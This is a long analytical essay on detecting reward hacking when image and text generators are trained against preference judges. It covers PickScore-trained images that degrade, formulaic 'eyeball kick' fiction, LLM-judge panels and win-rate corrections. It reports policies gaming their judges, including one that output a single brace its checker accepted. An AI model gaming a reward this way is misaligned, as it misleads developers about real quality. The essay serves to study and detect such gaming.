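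Another possibility is a halo effect, in which an attractive picture gets a better mark for realism because GPT-4o gives all three marks at once. This can't be the full explanation, since the realism and aesthetics marks moved in opposite directions when Hong and colleagues trained the larger model on HPS, and again when they added ArtifactReward.

The researchers' own inspection could also be wrong. They knew which reward had produced each picture, and they illustrate their conclusions with selected examples. EvalAlign, a benchmark whose grader was fine-tuned on human annotations, gives them weak support. After HPS training, its faithfulness score fell from 0.764 to 0.757 for the small model and from 0.869 to 0.854 for the large one. Nobody asked people to rate the trained models' pictures, so the question remains open for the small model. The comparison with ArtifactReward doesn't settle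 it either, because it shows only that training on HPS alone left room for more realism, which would be true even if HPS had done no harm.

The gain from 0.45 to 0.58 also warrants some caution, because ArtifactReward and the WISE grader are both language models and may miss the same flaws.

Niu and colleagues tested their grader, though mostly on other questions. They report that WiScore, which gives consistency 70% of the weight and realism only 20%, agreed with human judgements better than other automatic measures. That is little evidence about the realism mark by itself. When they replaced GPT-4o with two newer models, 13 image generators kept nearly the same order. But the scores changed, with the top generator falling from 0.62 to 0.50 under one replacement, so marks from different graders can't be compared. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) already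 calls the GPT-4o version the "legacy" protocol.

### What experts saw after training on PickScore

Human judgments provide better evidence that training on a preference score can make pictures worse. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 with a version trained by reinforcement learning on PickScore. The average PickScore rose from 21.70 to 22.82, but expert evaluators choosing between pairs of pictures judged the trained model's image quality to be lower. They judged quality, defined as fidelity, coherent structure and freedom from distortions, separately from beauty and agreement with the prompt.

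Training on a checkable reward did similar damage. When the reward was the share of requested text that a program could read in the picture, accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.91, but the experts found the pictures less beautiful and lower in quality. The text did become more legible, so whether to call this gaming depends on whether the developer wanted legible text or good pictures that happen to contain text.

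Mao and colleagues then updated PickScore during training. Whenever the policy's pictures began to outscore a set of high-quality reference images, the researchers retrained part of PickScore to tell the two apart. The new policy scored almost the same as the earlier one on the original PickScore, 22.78, but the experts preferred its image quality in 70% of comparisons, so the score hardly reflected a difference that people could see fairly easily.

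A third policy was trained with a reward from a small classifier that used the features of DINO, a general vision model, to separate reference images from generated ones. Its PickScore was only 21.90, so a developer choosing by that score would have picked the PickScore-trained policy instead. Yet the experts preferred the third policy's quality to that of the PickScore-trained policy 93.5% of the time.

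These win rates come from the developers of the winning method, and the paper gives two different counts of the judgements behind them. The main text gives 12,000, with 12 experts comparing pictures for 100 prompts in each setting. The appendix describes 100 questions with three annotators each, or 300 annotations. A 93.5% result would be striking with either count, but the closer comparisons would be uncertain with only 300 annotations.

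The experts' separate marks for beauty and quality also matter for detection. Mao and colleagues found that training tended to lower quality even with the adapting PickScore, although the experts preferred the trained model's aesthetics to the original's in 72.6% of comparisons. The larger Janus-Pro showed the same pattern on WISE. An evaluator who asked only which picture was more attractive would judge such a run a success.

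### Prose that impresses once

A malformed hand is visible at a glance, but comparable signs in fiction take slower reading to notice. The clearest description of them comes from literary criticism. *Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, a blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, examines stories by R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and by an experimental OpenAI model trained for fiction. It borrows the poet Allen Ginsberg's term "eyeball kick" for a flashy phrase that impresses the reader immediately. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which retold the argument in 2026, quotes a story in which a jar of a character's laughter shatters and the sound pools on the floor "like liquid amber". In another, a woman's shadow unspools from her feet and turns up coiled under the kitchen table.

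Either sentence might work once, but the problem becomes clear when a reader sees more of them. Nostalgebraist and another critic, Coagulopath, list the habits that recur across stories and even across different companies' models. The same 20 or 30 images keep returning, including shadows, echoes, whispers and heartbeats. Abstract things get physical properties, as the laughter does. Sentences repeatedly contrast what something isn't with what it is. The critics say that after about ten samples anyone can recognize R1's style on sight, and that asking for a different story brings more of the same.

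Their criticism suggests two simple checks. The first is to restate a striking sentence in plain words and see whether it still means something. The jar of laughter passes reasonably well, because it stands for the memory of a happy summer, but other phrases turn out to mean nothing. The second is to read ten stories written for unrelated prompts side by side, since a reader can't spot repetition across stories by reading only one.

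The blog Astral Codex Ten suggests that both models were "likely" trained on ratings from people with little experience of judging fiction. A model of limited ability would then learn a few simple tricks that sound literary for the half second before the reader notices they are empty. This would fit the earlier argument about ornate openings. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* makes the broader claim that preference training reduces diversity, making text sound like "ChatGPTese" and giving pictures "the Midjourney look".

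The link to preference training is still a hypothesis. The critics chose their own examples and had no scores showing that raters rewarded the phrases they dislike. A proper test would compare a model's stories from before and after preference training, using readers who don't know which are which. Some readers would see one story and others ten, because the criticism predicts that the trained model will do well with the first group and badly with the second.

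A judge that grades each story separately can't penalize a detail, such as a whispering shadow, for recurring across stories. Replacing hurried human raters with an LLM judge may not help with empty phrases, since GPT models have rated nonsense prose highly.

Ornate prose can also have a source other than reward hacking. Astral Codex Ten quotes a Kenyan writer who objects that ChatGPT writes like him and his classmates. Their primary-school examination rewarded essays that opened with a proverb and displayed a wide vocabulary, so pupils wrote "strode purposefully" instead of "walked". A model that learned from such prose could sound this way without having gamed a judge. But the pupils were writing to impress an examiner who marked them out of 40, so the style may itself have begun as a response to a proxy reward.

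### Signs and their innocent explanations

A sign counts as evidence against the training only if it has become more common since training began. The starting checkpoint and the later one should be compared using the same prompts and sampling settings, and the person looking for flaws should not know which checkpoint produced which output. Outside fiction, another sign is that answers grow longer and include more claims.

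| Sign | Weakness it suggests in the judge | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Colours grow more vivid whatever the prompt | Rewards colourfulness as if it were beauty | The intended audience likes vivid pictures |
| One large object in an empty scene | Checks only that the requested object is there | The prompts ask for product photographs or icons |
| Extra limbs, warped or merged objects | Can't see local structure, or gives flawed and clean images the same score | The model drew them just as often before training, or the prompt is surreal |
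| Attractive pictures that leave out part of the prompt | Gives too much weight to appearance | The prompt is ambiguous or asks for something impossible |
| Legible text in an ugly picture | Reads the text and ignores the rest | The user needs a readable sign and accepts the cost |
| Outputs score higher than work that experts admire | Rewards features that good work lacks | The policy has become better than the examples |
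| Striking phrases that mean little in plain words | Rewards a literary sound on a quick reading | The genre is ornate, or the model learned from ornate writers |
| The same images and sentence patterns in unrelated stories | Grades each story separately | The prompts are alike, or the client wants a house style |
| Longer answers with more claims | Mistakes length for thoroughness | The questions have become harder |

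## Choosing whose judgement counts as the reference

Whether vivid colours are a flaw depends on who the pictures are for. Evaluators therefore have to decide whose judgement counts before they can check a training judge against it. The choices are best made in this order:

1. Name the people whose preferences define the target.
2. Decide whether experts, users or a paid crowd will do the rating.
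3. Decide whether raters will score outputs one at a time or compare them side by side.
4. Measure how often the raters agree with each other, and with themselves on a second viewing.
5. Choose a model to stand in for them.

A developer who starts with the last option on the list, a well-regarded LLM judge, lets that model define the target. Nobody can then tell whether the judge is wrong, because there is nothing to compare its judgements with.

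### Experts, users or a crowd

The description of the population has to be specific enough to draw a sample from, such as "subscribers who read at least two crime stories a month" rather than "people who like good stories."

If a product is meant to please its users, their choices are the most direct evidence of whether it does. But users often judge quickly, and critics of R1's fiction argue that quick readers reward phrases they would find empty if they read more slowly. Experts read more slowly and notice structural faults, but they cost more and may not share the audience's taste. Crowd workers are easy to hire in large numbers and will compare exactly the outputs a developer shows them, though they may resemble neither the experts nor the people who would buy the stories.

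The classic case for using experts comes from the consensual assessment technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. In this technique, people who know a domain judge creative work independently of one another. Independence is essential, since critics who discuss a poem first may agree only because one of them is persuasive. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) cites Amabile for the finding that expert readers agree closely when they rank prose and poetry. This is evidence that experts share a standard, though it doesn't show that other readers share it too.

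Fein and colleagues used a crowd's judgement as the reference. Their 2025 benchmark draws on a Reddit forum where people post stories in answer to a prompt and readers vote for the ones they like. It contains 2,480 pairs of stories for testing and 43,827 for training. In each pair, the winner had clearly more votes despite being posted later, so longer exposure can't explain its lead. The researchers also balanced the pairs by length, because the longer story had won 65% of the time. A reward model trained without that step mostly learned to prefer the longer story.

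The votes still record the taste of one community. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that the winning stories often had a twist or a good joke. They also fitted a simple model to the votes. Sustained first-person narration had the largest weight of the features they list, and it counted against a story. A publisher of literary memoirs would not want to train a model on that preference.

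A model of Reddit's taste doesn't transfer well either. The best reward model trained on these votes picked the more popular story in 78% of the test pairs. On five writing benchmarks from other researchers, its accuracy ranged from 47% to 67%, and on three of them it was within three percentage points of chance. Those benchmarks consist largely of edited drafts and machine-written text, so the difference in raters only partly explains the drop.

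### Three definitions of taste

Three benchmarks from 2026 are presented as measures of taste, but one uses a panel of experts as its reference, another uses design awards and the third uses the later results of a decision.

*How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents TasteBench, which uses the majority choice of three experts as the reference. The experts compared 250 pairs of items, including posters, logos, book covers and technical diagrams, using a written rubric for choosing the better-crafted item regardless of popularity. They were unanimous on 247 pairs, and all five models tested agreed with them on every pair outside the visual category. Wu and colleagues conclude that most of the pairs were too easy.

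TasteBench lacks cases where taste is contested because its pairs were so lopsided to begin with. Its rules exclude any pair on which fewer than 60% of the raters agree, but this threshold can't exclude anything, because when three people choose between two options, at least two always agree. The lack of contested cases matters for detecting reward hacking, since a policy that has drifted slightly will produce close calls, and a judge's success on obvious contrasts is weak evidence of how it will handle them.

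In *DesignTaste*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) use award-winning work as the standard. They based 403 design briefs on winners of a poster competition and of the Art Directors Club awards, had six image generators answer each brief, and compared the results with the winners. A single model, gpt-6.1-sol, extracted and revised the briefs and then scored both the winners and the generated images, with no ratings from designers.

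One generator, ArtArk, scored higher on average than the prize-winners, by 1.4 points out of 100 on posters and 0.4 on the other designs. If awards define good design, this could mean that ArtArk matches professionals or that the judge misses what the juries saw. We can't tell which from the scores, because the juries never saw ArtArk's work. The benchmark's code is published under the account name ArtArk-AI, so an independent replication would be welcome. The comparison also leaves out most of the original designs' context, since the judge saw only one image of each winner and the briefs are reconstructions of what the client might have asked for.

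*The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines taste as choosing the option that later turns out better. Its benchmark, Taste-Bench, uses records of AI agents working on software and machine-learning problems. The questions come from points where two attempts diverged, or where an agent abandoned one approach for another that worked. A model sees the work up to that point and has to choose between the two directions. The best of 14 models chose correctly on 59.7% of the questions.

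The labels are unusually reliable. Two people reviewed a sample after seeing the results, and 170 of their 172 clear verdicts matched the labels. But this definition works only for checkable tasks, where a later result can settle the matter. Even there it leaves out most decisions, since only 10.8% of the candidate questions passed the filters. The nearest equivalent for fiction would be whether readers finish a story or return for another. Wu and colleagues exclude that kind of signal from their test labels because outrage can attract attention as easily as craft can.

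For a story-writing model, an expert panel is usually the most practical of the three authorities, as long as the developer wants to please experts and includes pairs that the experts disagree on.

### Scores or side-by-side comparisons

Two readers who give a story 6 and 8 out of 10 may still agree that it is better than another. Side-by-side comparison avoids differences in how people use a scale, and it can get a useful answer from a judge that rates nearly everything 7. It also produces win rates directly.

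However, comparisons are sensitive to position. In the original TasteBench pairs, the better item came first 95.6% of the time, so a program that always chose the first item would have matched the experts about as well as the models did. A program that used hints in the file names would have scored 91.2%. Wu and colleagues shuffled the positions before testing the models. Pan and colleagues asked every question twice, once in each order, and counted an answer only if it was right both times. Under this rule, random guessing scores 25%, and a model that always prefers the same position scores zero.

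The main advantage of separate scores is that they can show when both outputs are bad, which a win rate can't. A judge can also score several qualities of one output, which can expose a trade-off between them. In the study by Chen and colleagues, all six generators scored below the prize-winners on originality, though some scored above them on layout and finish.

Such marks have to be weighted before they can be combined, and the choice of weights can change the result. Chen and colleagues gave originality 30% of the total. If its weight rises above about 36% for the general designs, or 43% for the posters, ArtArk falls behind the prize-winners. Someone has to choose the weights on behalf of the population, preferably before seeing the results. For most detection work, the better default is to compare outputs side by side with those of a fixed early checkpoint, and to score separately the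 qualities that training might sacrifice.

### How agreement limits accuracy

No judge can agree perfectly with people who disagree with each other. Suppose that in every pair of stories, a randomly chosen rater picks the majority's favourite with probability p. Two raters then agree with probability

a = p² + (1 − p)².

The best possible judge always names the majority's favourite, so it matches a single rater's label with probability p. Solving for p gives

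p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

If raters agree on 68% of pairs, p is 0.8, and a judge that knew the group's preferences perfectly would score only 80%. Using the majority vote of several raters as the label raises this ceiling:

| Two raters agree on | Ceiling, one rater's label | Ceiling, majority of three | Ceiling, majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of pairs | 72% | 81% | 87% |
| 68% of pairs | 80% | 90% | 94% |
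| 82% of pairs | 90% | 97% | 99% |

Some real pairs are obvious and others split raters evenly, so the formula overestimates the ceiling for single-rater labels. Estimating the ceiling properly requires several ratings of each pair.

The best off-the-shelf judge on LitBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73% accuracy, which could be excellent or poor. The votes don't show how often two Reddit readers would agree on a pair, so the highest achievable accuracy is unknown. It must be at least about 78%, since the trained reward models reached that, so the off-the-shelf judge still had room to improve at predicting Reddit readers' preferences.

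The table also shows why a judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. When raters agree with each other 68% of the time, a judge that matches individual raters 75% of the time is still five points below the 80% ceiling, so its higher agreement rate doesn't mean that its taste is better than theirs.

Raters should also see some pairs twice, a few days apart and with the positions swapped. If they repeat their own choices 95% of the time but agree with each other on only 60% of pairs, they have stable but different tastes, and the population may be two groups. If both figures are near 60%, the options in each pair are too close or the raters aren't paying attention. LLM judges need the same check. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) tested them on several text-generation tasks and found that they are inconsistent with themselves too.

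Without such figures, even a large human study can be hard to interpret. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used their reward model to select the best and worst for each prompt. They then asked 46 crowd workers which of the two they preferred, and the workers chose the story the model had scored higher 56.4% of the time. Fein and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model works on new stories, but the margin is small for a comparison between the best and worst of 64. Perhaps the workers disagreed so much that no judge could have done better, or perhaps they agreed with each other but didn't share Reddit users' taste. Each pair had at least ten raters, which is enough to distinguish these explanations.

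### When several answers are defensible

Raters sometimes disagree because the question forces them to pick one answer when they would accept more than one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues studied this problem in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) and later named it rating indeterminacy.

Suppose a hundred readers have to say whether a story is original, yes or no. Thirty would accept only "yes", thirty would accept only "no", and forty would accept either. If thirty of those forty say "yes" when forced to choose, the vote is 60 to 40. A second group, in which 60 readers firmly believe "yes" and 40 firmly believe "no", gives the same result. But in the first group, 70 readers would accept "yes" and 70 would accept "no".

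This can lead a developer to pick the wrong judge. For example, an LLM judge might share the first group's mix of views but answer "yes" only a quarter of the time when both answers seem reasonable. Over many runs it would say "yes" 40% of the time, so it would appear to disagree with the readers, who say "yes" 60% of the time. A rival with the second group's firm views would match that 60% exactly and look like the better judge.

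Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable, or adding an option such as "maybe". In their first experiment, five commercial models rated whether online comments were toxic. The usual forced-choice test selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their method selected. The final version of their paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, and reports that forced-choice testing selected judges that performed up to 31% worse. These are the largest gaps they found, so many developers would see a smaller one.

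When raters compare two stories, the form could offer "equally good" and "depends on the reader" as separate answers. If a policy's outputs move from clear wins to "depends on the reader", a win rate based on forced choices may hide the change.

### Choosing a model to stand in

It makes sense to compare candidate judge models only after choosing the raters, using pairs those raters have labelled. Some of those pairs should come from the policy being trained, since a judge that does well on human-written stories may do worse on machine-written ones.

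Trained judges did better on LitBench than small open models used off the shelf, which scored only 56–60%. When Fein and colleagues trained a reward model to write out its reasoning before choosing, its accuracy fell to 72%, although this kind of reasoning often helps in mathematics. The wording of the instructions can also change whose taste a judge applies. In some prompts, they asked for the better story, and in others, they asked which story would get more votes on Reddit.

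The off-the-shelf judges tested on LitBench are now old, but newer ones aren't obviously better. *JudgeBreak*, a 2026 benchmark with 95 evaluation settings, compares reward models and GPT-5.4 with linear probes. A probe applies fixed weights to the numbers inside a language model, much as the LAION predictor does with those from CLIP. Probes on an open model with 32 billion parameters averaged 78.1% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the best reward model or GPT-5.4 without task-specific tuning. The comparison somewhat favours the probes because they learn from labelled examples, and they came first in only 43 of the 95 settings. Tuning GPT-5.4's instructions narrowed the gap on some tasks.

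Reward models agreed with experts only 11–15% of the time on creative writing that the experts had annotated, and this held for all 14 qualities they marked. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time, so the models were detecting something real about the texts but preferring what the experts considered worse. A developer who used one of these models as the reference for literary fiction could mistake a decline in quality for progress.

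Where annotators disagreed, every method in *JudgeBreak* reached only about 57%, both on preferences collected across cultures and on judgements of creativity. *JudgeBreak* attributes this to the labels. That is plausible, but the methods could also have all missed the same thing. Only the annotators' agreement rate could rule that out.

### When votes become a target

Even a well-chosen crowd stops being a good reference once developers optimize for its votes. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, and by 2025 it was the most influential public ranking of language models.

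*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about two million contests between models on Chatbot Arena and found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.

The arithmetic is the same as for best-of-n selection. If the 27 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points above that version's true value. If the versions differ, the company also learns which one the voters like most, which may be the one with the most agreeable style.

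The organizers replied that they publish a score only for the model a company releases, which stops companies from reporting their best test result. Simon Willison, a software developer who quoted the reply on his blog, objected that it ignores the main point, which is that companies can still choose the winner from dozens of candidates. According to the news site The Decoder, the organizers also denied that submitting several versions automatically gives an advantage. If the published score came only from new votes, it would contain none of the luck from private testing, but the released version would still be the one that best suited the voters, including their weaknesses.

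Singh and colleagues also tested what a company can gain from the site's data. As they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test set of similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This shows that the data are valuable for this kind of test, but it doesn't rule out that the model also improved at other things. Checking that would take a second test with different prompts and raters.

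Another part of the dispute is over what counts as an open model. Arena objected that open models make up 40.9% of the leaderboard, rather than the 8.8% it attributes to the paper. In the published paper, Singh and colleagues estimate that fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data and models with only their weights released received another 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

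Several of the critics work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. The critics recommend that the site publish every score, including those from private tests, and limit each company to about three private versions at a time. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* thanks them and promises improvements.

### Keeping the reference independent

The Arena dispute involved rival companies, but a developer can make a reference judge unreliable in the same way during a single training run. Four rules reduce the risk.

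**The reference judge should come from a different model family than the training judge.** A judge built on the same base model is likely to share the training judge's blind spots. Judges from different families also make some of the same errors, so this rule reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them. Chen and colleagues didn't fully follow it, since their judge and three of the six generators come from OpenAI, although none of those three ranked first.

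It helps to give the reference judge a different prompt and format from the training judge. If the training judge scores single stories against a rubric, the reference judge can compare pairs using instructions written by someone else. A phrase that happens to satisfy the rubric is then less likely to win the comparison too.

**The reference judge should have no role in training**, not even an indirect one such as filtering the data or writing feedback. *TO-Agents* (Stewart, Chen and Ahmed, 2026) describes a system that designs phone stands and beams with tree-like branches. Its judge was trained separately from the model that proposes the designs, a choice meant to give a more neutral opinion. But the designing model reads the judge's feedback and starts each revision from the latest design with the highest score. After four rounds, that score partly measures how well the system has adapted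 to the judge's preferences, so the study's separate human ratings are better evidence. Pan and colleagues were more careful and kept the model that wrote their questions off the panel that filtered them.

**It's better not to use the reference judge repeatedly to pick checkpoints.** Selecting on a judge optimizes against it, even if its scores never enter the reward. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, and the judge compares each with the original model on a separate set of 400 prompts. Each win rate has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so the best of the 20 will look nearly 5 points better than it is, on average. New comparisons for the winner remove that luck, but the selection has also favoured checkpoints that suit the judge's consistent preferences, and the same judge will still prefer them.

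Developers need some way to choose a checkpoint. The simplest solution is to use one judge to choose it and keep another, ideally a sample of the people named at the start, for a single comparison at the end.

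## Measuring the reference judge's own errors

Even an independent reference judge makes mistakes, and some may favour the trained policy. Developers often try to reduce these mistakes by asking several models and taking a majority vote. This works well only if the models make different mistakes.

### How many judges a panel is worth

Averaging the verdicts of k independent judges divides the variance of their error by k. Averaging helps less when the judges tend to be wrong about the same items. If each judge's error has variance σ² and each pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the average is

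σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

A smaller panel of fully independent judges would have the same variance. Its size is the effective number of judges:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The effective number of independent judges is k when r = 0 and 1 when r = 1. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/r, so adding judges of the same kind eventually gains almost nothing. For real panels, r is the average correlation over all pairs of judges.

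Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this correlation for nine language models from seven model families. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already answered each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct. He marked each model right or wrong on every item and calculated the correlation between the errors of all 36 pairs of models. The average was 0.391, which gives

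9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. In a simulation where models with the same error patterns voted independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1%, while independent voting would have produced less than one such item. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9% of the time.

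Errors would correlate somewhat in any panel because some items are harder than others, but in the simulation, difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between 94% and 72%. Disputed items aren't the main cause either, since the effective number of judges was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

These results weaken the case for relying on a different model family to make the reference judge independent of the training judge. Two models from the same family had an average error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between two models from different families, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. It is therefore better to measure the correlation between the two judges' errors than to assume that models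 from different developers make different mistakes.

A larger panel did no better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 models on three tasks of the same kind and found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective judges. They also compared the split in the panel's votes with the split in people's answers. A random sample of people would also reproduce that split with some error, which shrinks as the sample grows, so the panel's error can be expressed as the number of people who would have the same error. The 32 models did about as well as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people on the three tasks. They extrapolated that adding any number of similar models would raise these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. On a set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity, which is closer to a matter of taste, a different panel of 32 models did about as well as 1.5 people.

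A small panel can become more accurate when weaker models replace some of its most accurate ones. Li and colleagues replaced one or two of the top models in panels of five and seven with models that ranked 15th or lower. The best replacements raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, because the top models had made largely the same mistakes.

Weak judges can also be useful if labels are available. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) used labelled comparisons to learn how much weight to give each judge and to turn the votes into probabilities. In theory, a judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, since its votes can be reversed. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark of paired answers with known winners, a panel of 174 reward models gave the right answer a typical probability of about 99.4%, compared with 98.7% for the five most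 accurate models alone. Keeping the weak judges improved the probabilities, but dropping them can still help a panel pick the winner more often. In Kohli's study, using labels to weight each model's vote by its accuracy raised the panel's score on the main task only from 72.0% to 72.2%.

Both panel studies also needed labels, because the correlation between judges' errors, unlike their agreement, can't be computed without them. Two judges who agree on 90.5% of pairs might each be right 95% of the time and make independent mistakes, or each be right only 80% of the time with an error correlation of 0.70. Only a comparison with human choices can distinguish these cases.

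None of these experiments measured taste in fiction or pictures. The closest is Kohli's test, in which the nine models picked the better response in each of 1,000 pairs from the original RewardBench, where the right choice was known. Together, the nine models were equivalent to 1.99 independent opinions. For a subjective target, it is safer to assume that a panel provides about two independent opinions until human labels show otherwise.

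### Correcting a win rate

Researchers can use human labels to correct the reference's win rate, whether the reference is one judge or a panel. Suppose the judge compares stories from the trained policy with stories from an early checkpoint. Its *sensitivity* is the share of pairs it gets right when people prefer the trained policy's story, and its *specificity* is the share it gets right when people prefer the checkpoint's story.

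Let θ be the true win rate, meaning the share of pairs in which people prefer the trained policy's story. The judge reports a win for the trained policy either correctly, when people also prefer its story, or wrongly, when they don't. The observed win rate is therefore

observed = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

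Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges.

With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.7, an observed win rate of 65% implies a true rate of (0.65 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.5 = 70%. The judge's errors make the policy look slightly worse than it is. At these error rates, the observed rate is too low when the true rate is above 60% and too high when it is below.

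The formula also provides a check on the error rates. If they are right, the judge's win rate for the trained policy should fall between 30%, if people always prefer the checkpoint, and 80%, if they always prefer the trained policy. An observed win rate of 85% would imply an impossible true rate of 110%. A small excess could be chance, but a large one means the error rates don't apply to these outputs.

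To estimate the two rates, a developer asks people to judge a random sample of the comparisons and runs the judge on the same pairs. Suppose people judge 200 pairs and prefer the trained policy's story in 140. If the judge agrees on 112 of those, its sensitivity is 0.8. If it agrees on 42 of the other 60, its specificity is 0.7.

Both figures are uncertain because they come from small samples, and the correction magnifies the uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

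[p(1 − p)/n + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × t(1 − t)/m₀] / (s + t − 1)².

Here p is the observed win rate over n comparisons, s is the sensitivity estimated from m₁ labelled pairs, and t is the specificity estimated from m₀. Having the judge score more pairs shrinks only the first term. When the judge does little better than chance, the denominator is small and the result is very uncertain.

Now suppose that training has taught the policy to write stories that fool the judge. Its specificity has dropped to 0.5, while its sensitivity and the observed win rate haven't changed. The true rate is then (0.65 + 0.5 − 1) / 0.3 = 50%, so the training has brought no improvement that people can see. The table assumes that the judge has scored 1,000 comparisons and that people have labelled 200 from the same policy:

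| | Specificity 0.7 | Specificity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed win rate | 65% | 65% |
| Pairs where people prefer the trained policy | 140, judge right on 112 | 100, judge right on 80 |
| Pairs where people prefer the checkpoint | 60, judge right on 42 | 100, judge right on 50 |
| Corrected win rate | 70% | 50% |
| 95% interval after correction | 57% to 83% | 27% to 73% |
| 95% interval from the 200 human labels alone | 64% to 76% | 43% to 57% |

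A developer who still used the old specificity would report 70% in both cases. The uncorrected estimate of 65%, with an interval of about 62% to 68%, would look precise but also be wrong in both.

If people have already labelled 200 of the policy's comparisons, counting their choices gives a narrower interval than the correction does (last row of the table). Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is more precise than a direct count from the same number of labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, even at a true win rate of 50%, where the judge helps most. None of the seven judges they tested on human votes from Chatbot Arena met this condition, though GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark. For comparison, the best reward model on LitBench matched readers' votes on 78% of story pairs.

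Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, found much the same on questions with known answers. Eight models each judged the other seven models' answers. The correction would have saved human labels in 6 of the 56 pairings on a text benchmark and in none of the 56 on a benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, yet correcting its verdicts would have taken about four times as many human labels as a direct count. These calculations treat the judge's verdicts as free and unlimited, which favours the judge.

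The correction saves labels mainly when a developer measures the judge's error rates once and reuses them for many policies. But reinforcement learning is likely to change those rates.

### Error rates change when the policy changes

The reference judge's specificity can fall as the policy's stories change, even if the judge stays the same. Suppose it correctly rejects 80% of inferior stories in plain prose but only 30% of inferior stories in ornate prose. If a fifth of the policy's inferior stories are ornate, the judge's specificity is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70. If training raises that share to three-fifths, the specificity falls to 0.50. A training judge that rewards ornate prose could cause this shift, and the reference judge would wrongly accept a larger share of the inferior stories because it has the same weakness.

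Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, prove exactly how far the corrected rate goes wrong when someone reuses old error rates. Let s₀ and t₀ be the old sensitivity and specificity, and let s and t be the values for the new policy. With enough data, the corrected rate differs from the true rate θ by

[θ(s − s₀) + (1 − θ)(t₀ − t)] / (s₀ + t₀ − 1).

This result comes from putting the new policy's observed win rate into the correction formula with the old error rates, then subtracting θ. In the example, the sensitivity hasn't changed and the specificity has fallen by 0.2, so the error is (0.5 × 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.20, the difference between the reported 70% and the true 50%.

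The correction is accurate only if the numerator is zero, which happens when the error rates haven't changed or when their changes cancel out. Labelling more of the old policy's outputs doesn't help, because it only measures the old error rates more precisely. The ranking of two policies reverses if the worse one's error exceeds the better one's by more than the true difference in quality.

Asking the same judge repeatedly and taking the majority answer may increase its errors. A judge that correctly rejects 30% of inferior ornate stories would reject only about 22% by a majority of three independent answers, although its accuracy on plain stories would improve. A policy that has learned to write ornate stories would benefit from this.

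Ameur and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of LLM judges grading web agents, which they didn't rerun. The three judges' sensitivity was 0.84 to 0.88 on the shortest third of the agents' action records, but only 0.18 to 0.48 on the longest third. In Ameur and colleagues' own simulation of four agents, the correction with reused error rates was off by as much as 24.5 percentage points for one agent and never ranked all four correctly in 250 runs. None of these agents had been trained against the judge. The theorem applies to such training too, but nobody seems to have measured how far a reference judge's specificity falls during a training run on a subjective target.

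Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains accurate if the new policy's true win rate differs from the old one's, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. They acknowledge that judgements may also depend on an answer's length or style, which training for a judge's approval can easily change. In Huang and colleagues' mathematics experiment, for example, the policy learned to output a single opening brace, which its checker accepted. A strong judge can also be fooled, and its specificity on the outputs that fool it would be close to zero.

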